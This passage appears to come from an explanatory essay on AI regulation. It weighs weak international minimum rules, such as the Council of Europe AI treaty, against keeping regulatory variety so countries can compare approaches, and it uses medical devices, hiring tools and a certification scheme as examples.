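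The rules might also be weak, because the least willing country can refuse to agree to stronger ones. For example, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with members beyond the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. Countries that join must apply its duties to public authorities, but can choose other measures for private companies. A weak minimum can still be better than none if countries remain free to go further, but it does harm if it also acts as a maximum, as a complete federal override of state AI laws would.

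### The case for keeping some variety

Regulators learned a lot about medical devices because European and American rules differed. If both had adopted Europe's rule in 2005, fewer companies would have run the large trials that showed which devices worked, and if both had used the American one, researchers couldn't have compared early and late access. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so choosing one set of rules for the whole world would make mistakes harder to notice.

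People can learn from differing rules only if someone measures the results and the harm is common enough to count. Suppose ten countries have strict rules on dangerous models and ten have lax ones, and the lax rules raise each country's yearly risk of a disaster from 1% to 2%. After ten years, we would expect one disaster in the strict group and two in the lax group. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, so researchers would learn very little from a decade of extra risk. The disasters might also harm people in the strict countries.

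This objection is weaker for harms that stay within one country and happen often. Germany and Brazil could regulate hiring tools differently, and within a few years researchers could compare how often each country's employers wrongly rejected qualified applicants. Even for dangerous models, governments could agree that every developer must test whether its models help with cyberattacks, but let each country choose the method. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would allow this, since it would set minimum standards and let governments decide how to meet them. Countries could then compare a licensing system with compulsory audits without leaving anyone unprotected.
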